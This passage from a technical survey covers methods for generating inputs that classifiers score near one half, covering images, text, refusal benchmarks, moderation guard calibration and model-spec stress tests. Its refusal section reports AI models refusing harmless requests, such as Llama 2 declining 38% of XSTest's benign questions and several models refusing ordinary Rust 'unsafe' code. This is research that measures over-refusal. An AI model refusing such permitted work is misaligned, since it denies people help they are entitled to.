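| New layers, Gaussian loss | 96.3% | 32.8 | 5,074 | 32.2 |

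The new layers gave 2.4 to 2.9 times as many near-half images, but the FID at least doubled. The Gaussian loss raised the FID by a further six to eight points and the count by 15% at most. The best settings used a variance of 0.005. Only 51% to 66% of their outputs fell in the band, compared with the 84% expected from a Gaussian with that variance. Within each version, more accurate classifiers gave fewer near-half images and a worse FID, as expected if the inputs they score near one half lie farther from typical digits.

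Teixeira and colleagues judge the new design superior because it is more consistent. Two of their runs with the old design also suffered mode collapse, where a GAN produces nearly the same image whatever the code. For someone who wants a set of borderline images, though, the first row of the table looks better than the fourth. Generating images is cheap once the training is over, and one can throw away those outside the band. The 2,620 images left over from GASTeN have an FID of 9.2, less than half that of the 6,756 from the new design. (FID tends to come out higher on smaller samples, so the real difference may be larger still.)

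FID is also an awkward measure for this purpose. It compares generated images with ordinary 5s and 3s, few of which are ambiguous, so a generator that made only convincing in-between digits would still score badly for not making typical ones. A rise in FID can mean worse images or more unusual ones, and FID alone doesn't distinguish the two.

In later work on a successor, AmbiGAN, Teixeira et al. moved beyond digits and released sets of ambiguous X-ray, digit and clothing images. *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity* (Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024) looks for groups among such images.

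### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model offers a way to combine a fixed generator with a push towards the boundary, because it builds an image over many steps and each step can be corrected. In training, one mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t \epsilon$$

with more noise at later times $t$, and a network learns to predict the noise. Generation runs backwards from pure noise, with each step removing a little of it.

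Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, correct each step with the gradient of a loss. Their uncertainty guidance uses the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and a target that gives two chosen classes, $a$ and $b$, one half each:

$$\ell = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p_a - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln p_b$$

The loss is smallest when both probabilities are 0.5. The corrected step is

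$$x_{t-1} = \text{DDPM}^-(x_t) - \gamma\,\nabla_{x_t}\ell$$

where $\text{DDPM}^-$ is the model's ordinary denoising step and $\gamma$ is the guidance scale, which they set to 0.1. They used 50 denoising steps per image.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. For a condition $y$, such as "a tie between 3 and 7",

$$\nabla \ln p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \ln p(x_t) + \nabla \ln p(y \mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term, which points towards images like those in its training data. The negative of the classifier's loss is used as the second. Bayes-TrEx separates typicality from ambiguity in the same way, but here both terms are applied while the image is being generated.

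Cross-entropy also avoids the saturation problem. With two classes and a logit $z$, the derivative of $\ell$ is $\sigma(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. At a logit of 10 this is almost one half, while the derivative of $(p-0.5)^2$ is about 0.000045. The derivatives of GASTeN's two losses and Bayes-TrEx's penalties shrink for the same reason. With cross-entropy, the correction still has a usable direction when the classifier is nearly certain, as long as the logits have a gradient.

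Without the diffusion model, the same kind of guidance produced images that people could not recognise, and their answers were close to random. The diffusion model pulls each intermediate image back towards handwriting. This was not enough on its own, so Wei and colleagues also trained a small network to predict how often people would accept an image as a digit, and added it to the guidance. The network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's answers. After generating the images, they kept only those with a predicted acceptance above 0.5 and top two class probabilities both above 0.4. They then showed these digits to people to see how far their answers varied.

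They also tried guidance that raises the classifier's entropy without choosing classes. With ten digits, this pushes towards a ten-way tie rather than a two-way one. Booth and colleagues sampled ten-way ties directly, and the images were very blurry and hardly realistic.

Guidance of this kind has a weak point, which is that the classifier has learned from clean images but has to judge noisy ones. According to Vaeth et al. (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, guidance by an ordinary classifier fails unless something stabilises it. Their remedy has two parts. One is to apply the classifier to an estimate of the finished image, which rearranging the noise equation provides:

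$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\hat{\epsilon}}{a_t}$$

where $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the predicted noise. The other is to average the gradients over successive steps, so that their random parts cancel. With both, more than 99% of the samples came out in the desired class, while the FID rose by 5.1 points. Vaeth et al. were aiming for a single class, and a tie is a narrower target, but the mismatch between clean and noisy images is the same.

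### Mixing latent codes

Software-testing researchers have found the decision boundary with a different method, which needs no gradients. They treat the classifier as a program under test and look for inputs at which its behaviour changes.

SINVAD, by Kang and colleagues, starts from a real image $i_0$ and encodes it with a VAE. The search then minimises

$$\text{fitness}(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the predicted class has not changed} \\ \|E(i) - E(i_0)\| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

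where $E$ is the encoder. In effect this looks for the closest flip point, but with distance measured between latent codes. A genetic algorithm does the searching. It begins with noisy copies of the starting code, combines and mutates the best ones, and resets some of the numbers to their original values to stay close to the start.

Minimising the distance leaves the image just across the boundary, even though the fitness function doesn't include a target of 0.5. On MNIST, the average gap between the top two probabilities was 0.06, compared with 0.996 for ordinary test images. On ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the gap was 0.04, but the test images averaged only 0.20 because a weak classifier with many classes often spreads its probability across many of them. A small gap there may mean that the top two classes are both near 0.1 rather than 0.5.

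Kang and colleagues showed SINVAD's images to about 300 people for each of two datasets, MNIST and a set of handwritten letters. The raters also saw the real images SINVAD had started from and the versions that two standard adversarial attacks had made of them. They scored from one to five how much each image resembled each of the two classes. SINVAD's version was the most confusing of the four in 55% of cases for digits and 58% for letters, but its advantage over the better attack was only small to medium.

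Raters would also score noise equally low for both classes, so the SINVAD paper checked the sum of the two scores. The sum is 2 for an image that looks like neither class, and about 6 for either a clear digit (5 for its own class and 1 for the other) or an evenly ambiguous one. SINVAD's digits averaged 6.12 and real ones 6.24.

How often the search succeeds can indicate how many training labels were mixed up between two classes. Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed up the labels of two classes, trained classifiers on the data, and measured how often SINVAD could turn an image of one class into the other. On MNIST, with up to 10% of the labels mixed, the rise in this success rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the amount of mixing, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary test error.

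Mimicry, by Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, uses a StyleGAN, a kind of GAN whose code has a separate part for each layer of the generator. The early layers tend to control overall shape, the middle ones texture, and the last ones colour. Mimicry generates an image of one class, notes the class that the classifier ranks second, and generates an image of that class too. It then mixes the two codes layer by layer:

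$$w' = \kappa w_0 + (1-\kappa) w_g$$

where $w_0$ and $w_g$ are the codes of the original and the target image, and $\kappa$ holds one mixing weight per layer. The result could have the shape of a car, say, and the colouring of a truck. An evolutionary optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{p_1 + p_2}$$

and a further objective favours weights unlike those it has already tried. The fraction is zero for any exact tie, whether the two classes have 0.5 each or 0.2 each, so Weißl and colleagues separately measured how far the final probabilities were from 0.5 and 0.5. By that measure Mimicry came closer to the boundary than SINVAD on every dataset, although on MNIST the difference could have been due to chance.

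They then showed about 20 raters per dataset ten images from each method and asked which classes the raters could recognise. The first pair of columns gives the share of searches that ended at a boundary that did not involve the original class.

| Dataset | Drifted: Mimicry | Drifted: SINVAD | Any class recognised: Mimicry | Any class recognised: SINVAD | One of the two classes recognised: Mimicry | One of the two classes recognised: SINVAD |
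|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 1% | 97% | 79% | 88% | 63% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 5% | 94% | 76% | 70% | 48% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1% | 23% | 87% | 67% | 57% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 30% | 80% | 59% | 56% | 38% |
| ImageNet, 128 × 128 pixels | 7% | 59% | 71% | 71% | 25% | 31% |

Mimicry does well on digits but much worse on photographs. For ImageNet, three quarters of the answers named neither of the two classes that the classifier scored about equally. SINVAD scored slightly higher on ImageNet only because it mostly blurs the original picture, so the original object often remains visible. The last two columns overstate the ambiguity, because an image that everyone assigns to the original class counts as a full success. On CIFAR-10, for example, raters named the original class 47% of the time and the target class 9%.

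The 2026 follow-up, *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, simplifies the search to bisection on a single mixing weight. It also pulls each code towards the average code $\bar{w}$ before mixing:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$$

Values of $\psi$ below 1 give more typical but less varied images, much as the term $\|z\|^2$ does in Bayes-TrEx. On MNIST, setting $\psi$ to 0.6 raised human acceptance from 44% to 80% (from 11 to 20 images out of 25), while the average perceptual difference between accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On CIFAR-10, the same setting raised acceptance from 52% to 68%. With so few images per setting, the general trend is more reliable than the exact best value of $\psi$.

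*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also moves each starting image towards examples of other classes. In tests on ten classifiers, its method exposed more faults than comparable latent searches, and many of the images it generated stayed close to the originals.

### Larger images

Most of the evidence so far comes from images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels and from outdated generators. Diffusion models can now produce convincing photographs, and researchers who test classifiers have begun using them, though usually for purposes other than finding inputs scored near one half.

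*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called HyNeA to ImageNet objects, faces and driving scenes. HyNeA keeps a large diffusion model frozen and attaches a second network that can change the model's internal signals but initially has no effect. It generates an image from noise, runs the classifier on it, and adjusts the second network until the finished image produces the desired output. It repeats this procedure for every test image. Because the loss is computed on the finished image, the classifier is never run on a noisy one, but the gradient must pass back through all the denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory.

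Weissl and colleagues report 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generators in a similar running time, and raters judged the images up to 90% more realistic. They search for images that a person would label one way and the classifier another, which are almost the opposite of images that are ambiguous to both. The user specifies the loss and could replace it with Wei and colleagues' loss for a tie, but the results for misclassification do not show how realistic those images would be.

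*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) comes closer to the boundary in one respect, because it adds an entropy term to the denoising steps to generate hard training images for a classifier with 100 ImageNet classes. But like Wei and colleagues' guidance without chosen classes, this can lead to a tie among many classes instead of two.

Another method, from *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026), pulls the image towards two classes at once. One pull uses the noisy image and the other uses the estimate of the finished image. If both had equal strength and applied to the same image, they would add up to twice Wei and colleagues' correction, since raising $\ln p_a + \ln p_b$ is the same as lowering $\ell$. The method gives better images when the two classes already look alike, which fits Bayes-TrEx's failure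 to find anything between a 0 and a 7.

Wei and colleagues extended their experiment to nine groups of ImageNet classes, using what they call controversial guidance, which steers two classifiers towards different answers. Each classifier may give its own answer a high probability, so the images need not score near one half on either.

*BOOD* (2025) deliberately crosses the boundary. It alters an image's features until the predicted class changes, then uses a diffusion model to turn the altered features into a picture. But it uses these pictures as examples of inputs that belong to none of the known classes, whereas Bayes-TrEx treats images from the boundary as realistic members of the data. Which approach is right probably depends on the pair of classes, since there are real digits between 4 and 9 but hardly any real objects between a shark and a hen.

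### Access, cost and coverage

The methods ask for very different things from the classifier. The running times below come from different machines, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Needs from the classifier | Must train for each classifier | Cost of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-TrEx, Booth and colleagues | gradients, or probabilities with a slower sampler | nothing | about 39 minutes per pair of digits |
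| GASTeNv2, Teixeira and colleagues | gradients | a whole GAN | one run of the generator per image |
| Uncertainty guidance, Wei and colleagues | gradients | nothing | 50 guided steps per image |
| SINVAD, Kang and colleagues | predicted labels | nothing | about 3 seconds per digit |
| Mimicry, Weißl and colleagues | probabilities | nothing | 79 seconds per digit, 413 per ImageNet image |
| HyNeA, Weissl and colleagues | gradients | an added network for each image | repeated runs of the whole diffusion process |

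Bayes-TrEx takes 2,000 steps of 1.18 seconds each for a pair of digits, or about 30 hours for all 45 pairs. SINVAD is the one method in the table that works unchanged when the user can only query the classifier and see its output. GASTeNv2 makes sense when the classifier is fixed and the user wants thousands of images, because the training effort is then spread over all of them.

The methods also differ in how much of the boundary they cover. Bayes-TrEx can in principle sample the whole boundary between two classes, but an MCMC chain may stay in one part of it, and Booth and colleagues describe MCMC in large latent spaces as an unsolved problem. A GASTeN generator covers one pair of classes and may produce only a few distinct images. SINVAD and Mimicry start from many separate images, which spreads out the results, but each search finds only the part of the boundary near its starting point.

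A search can find only images that the generator can make. Kang and colleagues ran unusual digits through VAEs with very short codes, which reconstructed one 7 as a 3, a 4 or a 9, depending on the VAE. They advise against codes of fewer than ten numbers, but Bayes-TrEx used five. Photographs are harder to reconstruct. A classifier for ten ImageNet-32 classes correctly labeled 67% of the original images, but only 60% after a large VAE had reconstructed them and 33% after a simple one had. A generator is most likely to make odd, hard-to-read cases look more typical, and these are also the cases most likely to be ambiguous in reality.

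Longer codes reduce this loss but probably bring back some of the trouble with searching over pixels, because the search can more easily reach a tie without making the picture look ambiguous. A code of five numbers leaves little room for a change that the classifier reacts to and a person overlooks. SINVAD's digit codes have 400 numbers, about half as many as the image has pixels, so they leave more room for such changes.

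## Generating borderline text

The searches described so far mostly make small changes to an input's pixels or latent code. Text does not allow this, because no sentence lies halfway between "the plot is gripping" and "the plot is dull". Language models turn words into lists of numbers, so a classifier has a gradient with respect to those numbers, but following it usually leads to a point that matches no word. The film-review classifier with two word counts has the same problem. Rounding Review A's closest flip point to whole words gives a review that scores only 0.08.

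Even a possible set of word counts may not correspond to a single sentence. Zarecki and Markovitch (2018), in *Textual Membership Queries*, distinguish the features a classifier works with from the texts that people read. "Man bites dog" and "dog bites man" have the same word counts, while one count each for "man", "dog" and "cat" matches no proper sentence. A search therefore has to edit the text itself, because it can't work out the ideal features and translate them back into text for someone to label.

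Small edits also change the true label more easily in text than in images. A photograph of a ship still shows a ship after its pixels shift by one brightness step, but adding "not" to a review can reverse its meaning, so we can't assume that a rewritten sentence keeps the original's label.

### Proposing, scoring and keeping rewrites

Programs usually generate borderline text in a loop. The program starts from a real sentence and proposes several rewrites, by swapping single words or asking a language model for variations. The classifier scores each rewrite, and the program keeps those that score nearest one half and varies them again. This method requires the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients.

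The following example uses invented sentences and scores.

| Round | Sentence | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The acting is superb and the plot is gripping. | 0.97 |
| 1 | The acting is superb and the plot is exciting. | 0.96 |
| 1 | The acting is awful and the plot is gripping. | 0.22 |
| 1 | The acting is superb and the plot is slow. | 0.71 |
| 2, from 0.71 | The acting is decent and the plot is slow. | 0.31 |
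| 2, from 0.71 | The acting is superb but the plot is slow. | 0.58 |
| 2, from 0.71 | The acting is superb and the plot is dull. | 0.44 |
| 3, from 0.44 | The acting is excellent and the plot is dull. | 0.45 |
| 3, from 0.58 | The acting is good but the plot is slow. | 0.51 |

Hill climbing, the simplest version, keeps only the best rewrite from each round. Here the score goes from 0.97 to 0.71 to 0.44 and then barely gets closer to 0.5. Beam search keeps several rewrites per round. Keeping two from round 2 lets it also vary the sentence that scored 0.58, which leads to one that scores 0.51.

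Most readers would probably call the last sentence a mixed review. But the loop would also keep "Nobody could call this superb film dull" if the classifier reacted to both "superb" and "dull" and gave it 0.50. Any reader would recognise that sentence as praise. Like the ship that still looks like a ship at its flip point, it reveals a flaw in the classifier, yet it gets the same score as a truly mixed review.

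Zarecki and Markovitch built an early version of this loop for cases with no pool of unlabelled text to choose from. They started with only ten labelled sentences. Their program could replace any verb, noun or adjective with one of the ten nearest words in a word-embedding model, which places words close together if people use them in similar contexts. It discarded replacements that broke the sentence's grammatical structure. The program used hill climbing or beam search to make about four replacements in a row, searching for sentences on which the current classifier was most uncertain.

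They tried this on five sets of sentences, three labelled for sentiment, one for subjectivity and one for hate speech. Both searches gave more accurate classifiers than random replacements did, and significantly more accurate ones than dictionary synonyms did. On some sets, the classifiers were nearly as accurate as those trained on real, newly labelled sentences. Guided search changed the sentences' labels more often than random edits did, as expected if it was moving them toward the boundary. A neural text generator trained on the same ten sentences produced strings such as "x this film."

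The labeller in these experiments was another classifier, trained on the full dataset and between 86% and 95% accurate. A classifier returns a label even for a garbled sentence, so the results do not show whether the method avoids the unreadable queries that made Baum and Lang's approach fail.

### Contrast sets

A loop guided by a classifier finds that classifier's boundary. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start from the true boundary instead. An expert edits a test example slightly so that its correct label changes. In a task about the order of events, for instance, replacing "once" with "before" in "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" reverses the order. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

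Sentences are discrete, so a surface dividing them is hard to picture. Gardner and colleagues instead define the local boundary around a text as the set of all texts within some distance of it, each with its correct label. They let experts judge which texts were close enough, and kept models out of the editing because seeing a model's output would bias the edits towards that model's particular mistakes.

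Researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did worse on all ten sets than on the original examples. Each new example took one to three minutes to make in most cases. On IMDb film reviews, a classifier based on the language model BERT correctly classified 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited versions. The researchers also classified reviews that others had edited, and scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

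The classifier got both reviews right in 77.8% of the pairs. This is about as low as its accuracies on the originals and the edited versions allow, so it rarely got both reviews in a pair wrong. Because the two reviews have opposite labels, getting exactly one right means giving both the same label. So in roughly a fifth of the pairs, the classifier put both reviews on the same side of its decision boundary, although people separate them easily.

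Both reviews in such a pair are unambiguous. Like the two starting points of a bisection, they lie on opposite sides of the boundary but need not score near one half. Experts cannot write every possible edit, so a model that passes may still be wrong about others.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Contrast sets also suit language models that must decide whether to answer or refuse a request. False refusals, in which a harmless request falls on the wrong side of the model's boundary, are rare in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and some of those refusals were probably justified.

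*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" It also includes 200 harmful counterparts, changed as little as possible from the harmless questions, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless questions alone. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 22% in part. Without that prompt, it refused 14% outright.

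XSTest is now almost too easy for recent models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its prompts. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, used a language model to turn harmful requests into harmless ones on related subjects, and three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. From the resulting 80,000 prompts, they selected about 1,000 that several of the largest or newest models had refused. Across 32 models, those that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

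Some of the labels in that harder subset may be wrong. The panel of models accepted 16% of the prompts that experts labeled harmful. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewrites were harmful, which they consider an upper limit, only 1.8% of the accepted ones would be harmful. But 1.8% of 80,000 is about 1,400 prompts, more than the whole subset contains. Selecting the prompts that models refuse also selects those they were right to refuse, so the harmful share of the subset could be well above 1.8%.

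*EVOREFUSE* (2025) describes an evolutionary search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an instruction to provoke a refusal and explains why each version is still harmless. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution but differ in what the user wants, such as a factual explanation or a piece of advocacy, so a model can't pass the test by reacting only to the topic.

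Researchers often call such prompts borderline, but a model may not be close to changing its answer to them. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines a language model's decision boundary as the prompts for which its two most probable responses are equally probable, and notes that this boundary may be impossible to compute exactly in practice. A more practical measure is how often the model refuses the same prompt across repeated trials.

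Cui and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.5% of the harder subset at a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. If the average probability of refusal was about 0.955, at most roughly 11% of the prompts can have had a refusal probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Most of the subset therefore lies well inside the refusal region for this model.

*RefusalBench* (2026) similarly hints that a model usually gives the same answer each time it receives a prompt. It includes 12 harmless prompts about biological research, and the testers ran each one five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 55 of the 60 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 25. The testers repeated this with four other framings, which gives ten counts for the two models. Nine of them are multiples of five, as one would expect if answers rarely varied between runs of the same prompt.

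Changing the framing could shift the refusal rate far more than chance would. On the full set of 36 prompts, not all of them harmless, Amazon's Nova Pro refused in 0.6% of runs with the original framing and in 86.7% with one of the others.

### The scores of moderation models

Many services use a separate guard model to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Most guards are language models that produce the label as their next word. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) take the logits of the two possible labels and apply softmax to those alone, which makes the guard a two-class classifier.

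They tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks and measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The best guard for requests had an average error of 14.4%, and the best for answers 11.4%. In three of the four guards they examined most closely, most predictions had confidence above 90%. Like an overconfident image classifier, such a guard would give few requests in a pool a score near one half.

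A guard's score can also jump over the values near one half. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, showed several guards a question about someone's credit card details one word at a time. In the conventional guards, the probability of "unsafe" rose sharply when the words "credit card details" appeared, and moving that phrase within the sentence could reverse the verdict. A search that edits whole phrases may therefore skip the band from 0.4 to 0.6.

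Lek and colleagues' own guard classifies a request indirectly, by hiding words in it and measuring how well it can restore them, first assuming the request is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The logit is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. The guard's calibration error was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard.

Guards that write out their reasoning first produce even fewer scores near one half. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that one such guard gave a score of practically zero or one in 99.8% of cases. Its verdict also rarely changed when it reasoned about the same text again, with two runs disagreeing only 2.5% of the time. A text with an even chance of either verdict would produce disagreement half the time, so at most about 5% of the texts can have had a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of either verdict.

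Na's alternative guard gives a score without written reasoning, and its calibration error was 4.3%. When it abstained on the half of the cases where its confidence was lowest, its error fell from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the rest. Its error on the abstained cases must therefore have been about 29%, still well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Passing cases on takes up reviewers' time. *UniGuard* (2026) points out that a poorly calibrated guard can look accurate by deciding only a few easy cases itself and sending the rest to a person or a stronger model.

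### Stress-testing written policies

A request can also be borderline because the rules do not settle it. AI companies write specifications for how their models should behave, and use them in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in these specifications by generating requests in which two values conflict.

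Three language models wrote requests based on 150,000 random pairs of values from a list of 3,307. Each pair yielded a fairly neutral request and two variants, each slanted towards one of the values. In one example, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. This request sets obedience to instructions against the interests of the business. More than 410,000 requests remained after filtering.

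Twelve models answered the requests. For each of the two values in a request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and then placed the twelve real answers on it. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one to measure disagreement. They selected requests where it was at least 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart.

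To test whether disagreement points to problems in the rules, they checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models from different companies judged each answer, and the majority decided whether to flag it as a breach or as unclear. Each row below covers 1,000 requests.

| Requests | No answer flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
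| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five very different answers all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. The last row gives the best evidence of this because its five models share a specification, whereas models from different companies may differ because their makers want different things. Even in that row, about 95% of the requests had at least one answer that passed. Disagreement was therefore much more often due to some models breaking the rules, or to rules that allowed several answers, than to rules that no answer could satisfy.

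The judges agreed only moderately, with any two giving the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge approved the answer because it contained no false statements, while another counted the omissions as a breach of factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such splits to different readings of the specification, so some flagged answers in the table reflect its vague wording rather than clear breaches.

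The method also exposed false refusals. Several larger models refused to write code with Rust's "unsafe" feature, an ordinary part of the programming language, although smaller versions complied. But a search for disagreement misses cases where all models make the same mistake. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues consider a breach of the specification's rule that no topic is off limits.

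Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure the vagueness of the policy itself. A language model receives two policies on the same subject and writes cases that comply with one but violate the other. Raters then judge whether each policy permits each case. If their average answer is $\bar{x}$, with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", the case's disagreement score is

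$$d = 4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$$

The score is 1 when the raters split evenly and 0.36 when they split nine to one. A policy's ambiguity is its average score over all cases. An even split among raters corresponds to a classifier's score of one half and has the same drawback. Raters who are all undecided produce the same $d$ as raters who are certain but evenly divided. Dong and colleagues therefore separate the score into the indecision of individual raters and the disagreement between them.

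They tested the measure on 20 university speech policies, with 30 people rating each. Scores from raters simulated by a language model had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the scores from people. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was gave a much weaker correlation. The test used real campus disputes, so it provides little evidence of how well generated cases would work.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the entropy of judgments across a set of reasonable interpreters for the same purpose, and proposes reducing it by rewriting the rule or restricting how interpreters may read it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes rewriting rules in practice. Models from different companies apply a written labelling policy to real conversations, and an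 AI tool traces each disagreement to a section of the policy and drafts a correction for a person to review. The models come from different companies because related models share biases, which makes agreement among related models poor evidence that a rule is clear.

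## What the samples show about a decision boundary

Inputs scored near one half help explain a classifier only once someone summarises them, either by measuring the shape of the boundary they lie on or by looking for features that many of them share. DeepDIG, the method of Karimi and colleagues, measures the boundary's shape.

### How DeepDIG builds its samples

DeepDIG handles one pair of classes at a time, a source class $s$ and a target class $t$. It first trains an autoencoder $A_1$, an encoder and decoder like those of a VAE, on images of class $s$. The loss is

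$$L_1 = \sum_{x_s} \left( \|x_s - A_1(x_s)\|^2 + \alpha\,\text{CE}\bigl(f(A_1(x_s)),\,t\bigr) \right)$$

The first term keeps the rebuilt image close to the original. The second is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier $f$ assigns the rebuilt image to class $t$. Karimi and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.8. The resulting image resembles class $s$ but gets the label $t$.

A second autoencoder then moves these images back across the boundary, using the same loss with $s$ as the target. Each original image now has two altered versions, close together but on opposite sides. DeepDIG bisects between them until the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than 0.0001. It then repeats the procedure with the classes swapped to approach the boundary from both sides.

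The bisection fails if a midpoint falls in a third class. This makes the procedure stricter than Karimi and colleagues' definition of the boundary, because the two chosen classes must tie for the highest score. That score can still be below one half, so some of DeepDIG's samples may not score near one half.

Karimi and colleagues tried DeepDIG on six networks, two for each of three datasets, with one pair of classes per dataset (the digits 1 and 2, trousers and pullovers, cars and birds). For comparison, they also bisected directly between randomly paired training images. DeepDIG's bisections succeeded 93% to 99% of the time on digits and clothing and 71% to 74% of the time on CIFAR-10. The random pairs succeeded 16% to 79% of the time on digits and clothing and 12% to 14% on CIFAR-10, probably because a long line between two photographs is more likely to pass through a third class.

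The random pairs also produced superimposed images, such as trousers on top of a pullover, while Karimi and colleagues judge DeepDIG's digits and clothes indistinguishable from real ones. But those realistic images may not look ambiguous, because the loss rewards likeness to the original image and not likeness to both classes. A borderline image that anyone would call an ordinary 2 is more like the ship at its flip point than like a digit that is hard to read.

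### What DeepDIG measures

The first measure counts how often the label changes along a straight line between two borderline samples. DeepDIG checks $m$ points on the line, divides the number of changes by $m$, and averages over many lines. If the boundary were flat, the label could change at most once per line. The result depends on $m$, so results are comparable only when they use the same $m$.

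The other two measures use the network's embedding, the list of numbers that its last hidden layer computes for an input. Karimi and colleagues train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the embeddings of the training images. The SVM finds the flat surface that separates two classes with the widest margin. The two measures are how far the borderline samples lie from this surface and how many of them fall on the side of the class that DeepDIG started from.

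| Network | Test accuracy | Label changes | Distance to SVM surface, test images | Distance to SVM surface, borderline | SVM accuracy, borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.8% | 0.037 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 40% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 97.6% | 0.018 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 58% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 89.1% | 0.035 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 37% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 88.2% | 0.017 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 83% |
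| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 82.7% | 0.035 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 84.7% | 0.038 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 39% |

The borderline samples lie much closer to the SVM's decision surface than the test images do, so they are between the classes in the embedding too. Karimi and colleagues interpret low SVM accuracy on these samples as a sign of a complicated boundary in the embedding. Across the six networks, lower accuracy tended to occur with more label changes (correlation −0.86).

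That reading is doubtful, because the last layer of these networks is linear. Each logit is a weighted sum of the embedding $h$ plus a constant, so two classes tie where

$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot h + (b_s - b_t) = 0$$

This equation describes a flat surface, so the boundary between two classes is flat in the embedding of every network, and the borderline samples lie almost exactly on it. The last two columns measure how much the SVM's flat surface differs from the network's, not how complex the boundary is.

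The count of label changes doesn't have this problem. It is about twice as high for the convolutional networks as for the fully connected ones. On all three datasets, the network with more label changes was also more accurate. Karimi and colleagues still suggest that some users might prefer the fully connected networks for their simpler boundaries. They attribute GoogLeNet's higher count partly to an excessive number of parameters, but by their own figures GoogLeNet has 6 million parameters and ResNet has 21 million. The difference in counts, 0.038 against 0.035, was measured on one pair of classes and may not need an explanation. *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (2020) also found, in nine networks, that a larger architecture did not necessarily give the boundary more pieces.

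Comparisons within one network are probably more useful. Karimi and colleagues ran DeepDIG on all 45 pairs of digits for the convolutional MNIST network. Among the pairs that include 0, the label changed most often for 0 and 9, which both contain a loop, and least often for 0 and 5. They suggest a developer could use results like these to decide which classes need more training data.

### Prototypes of the boundary

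Gomes and colleagues look for features that the inputs on a boundary share by picking out prototypes, a few images that represent the rest. A single number for the boundary doesn't describe those features.

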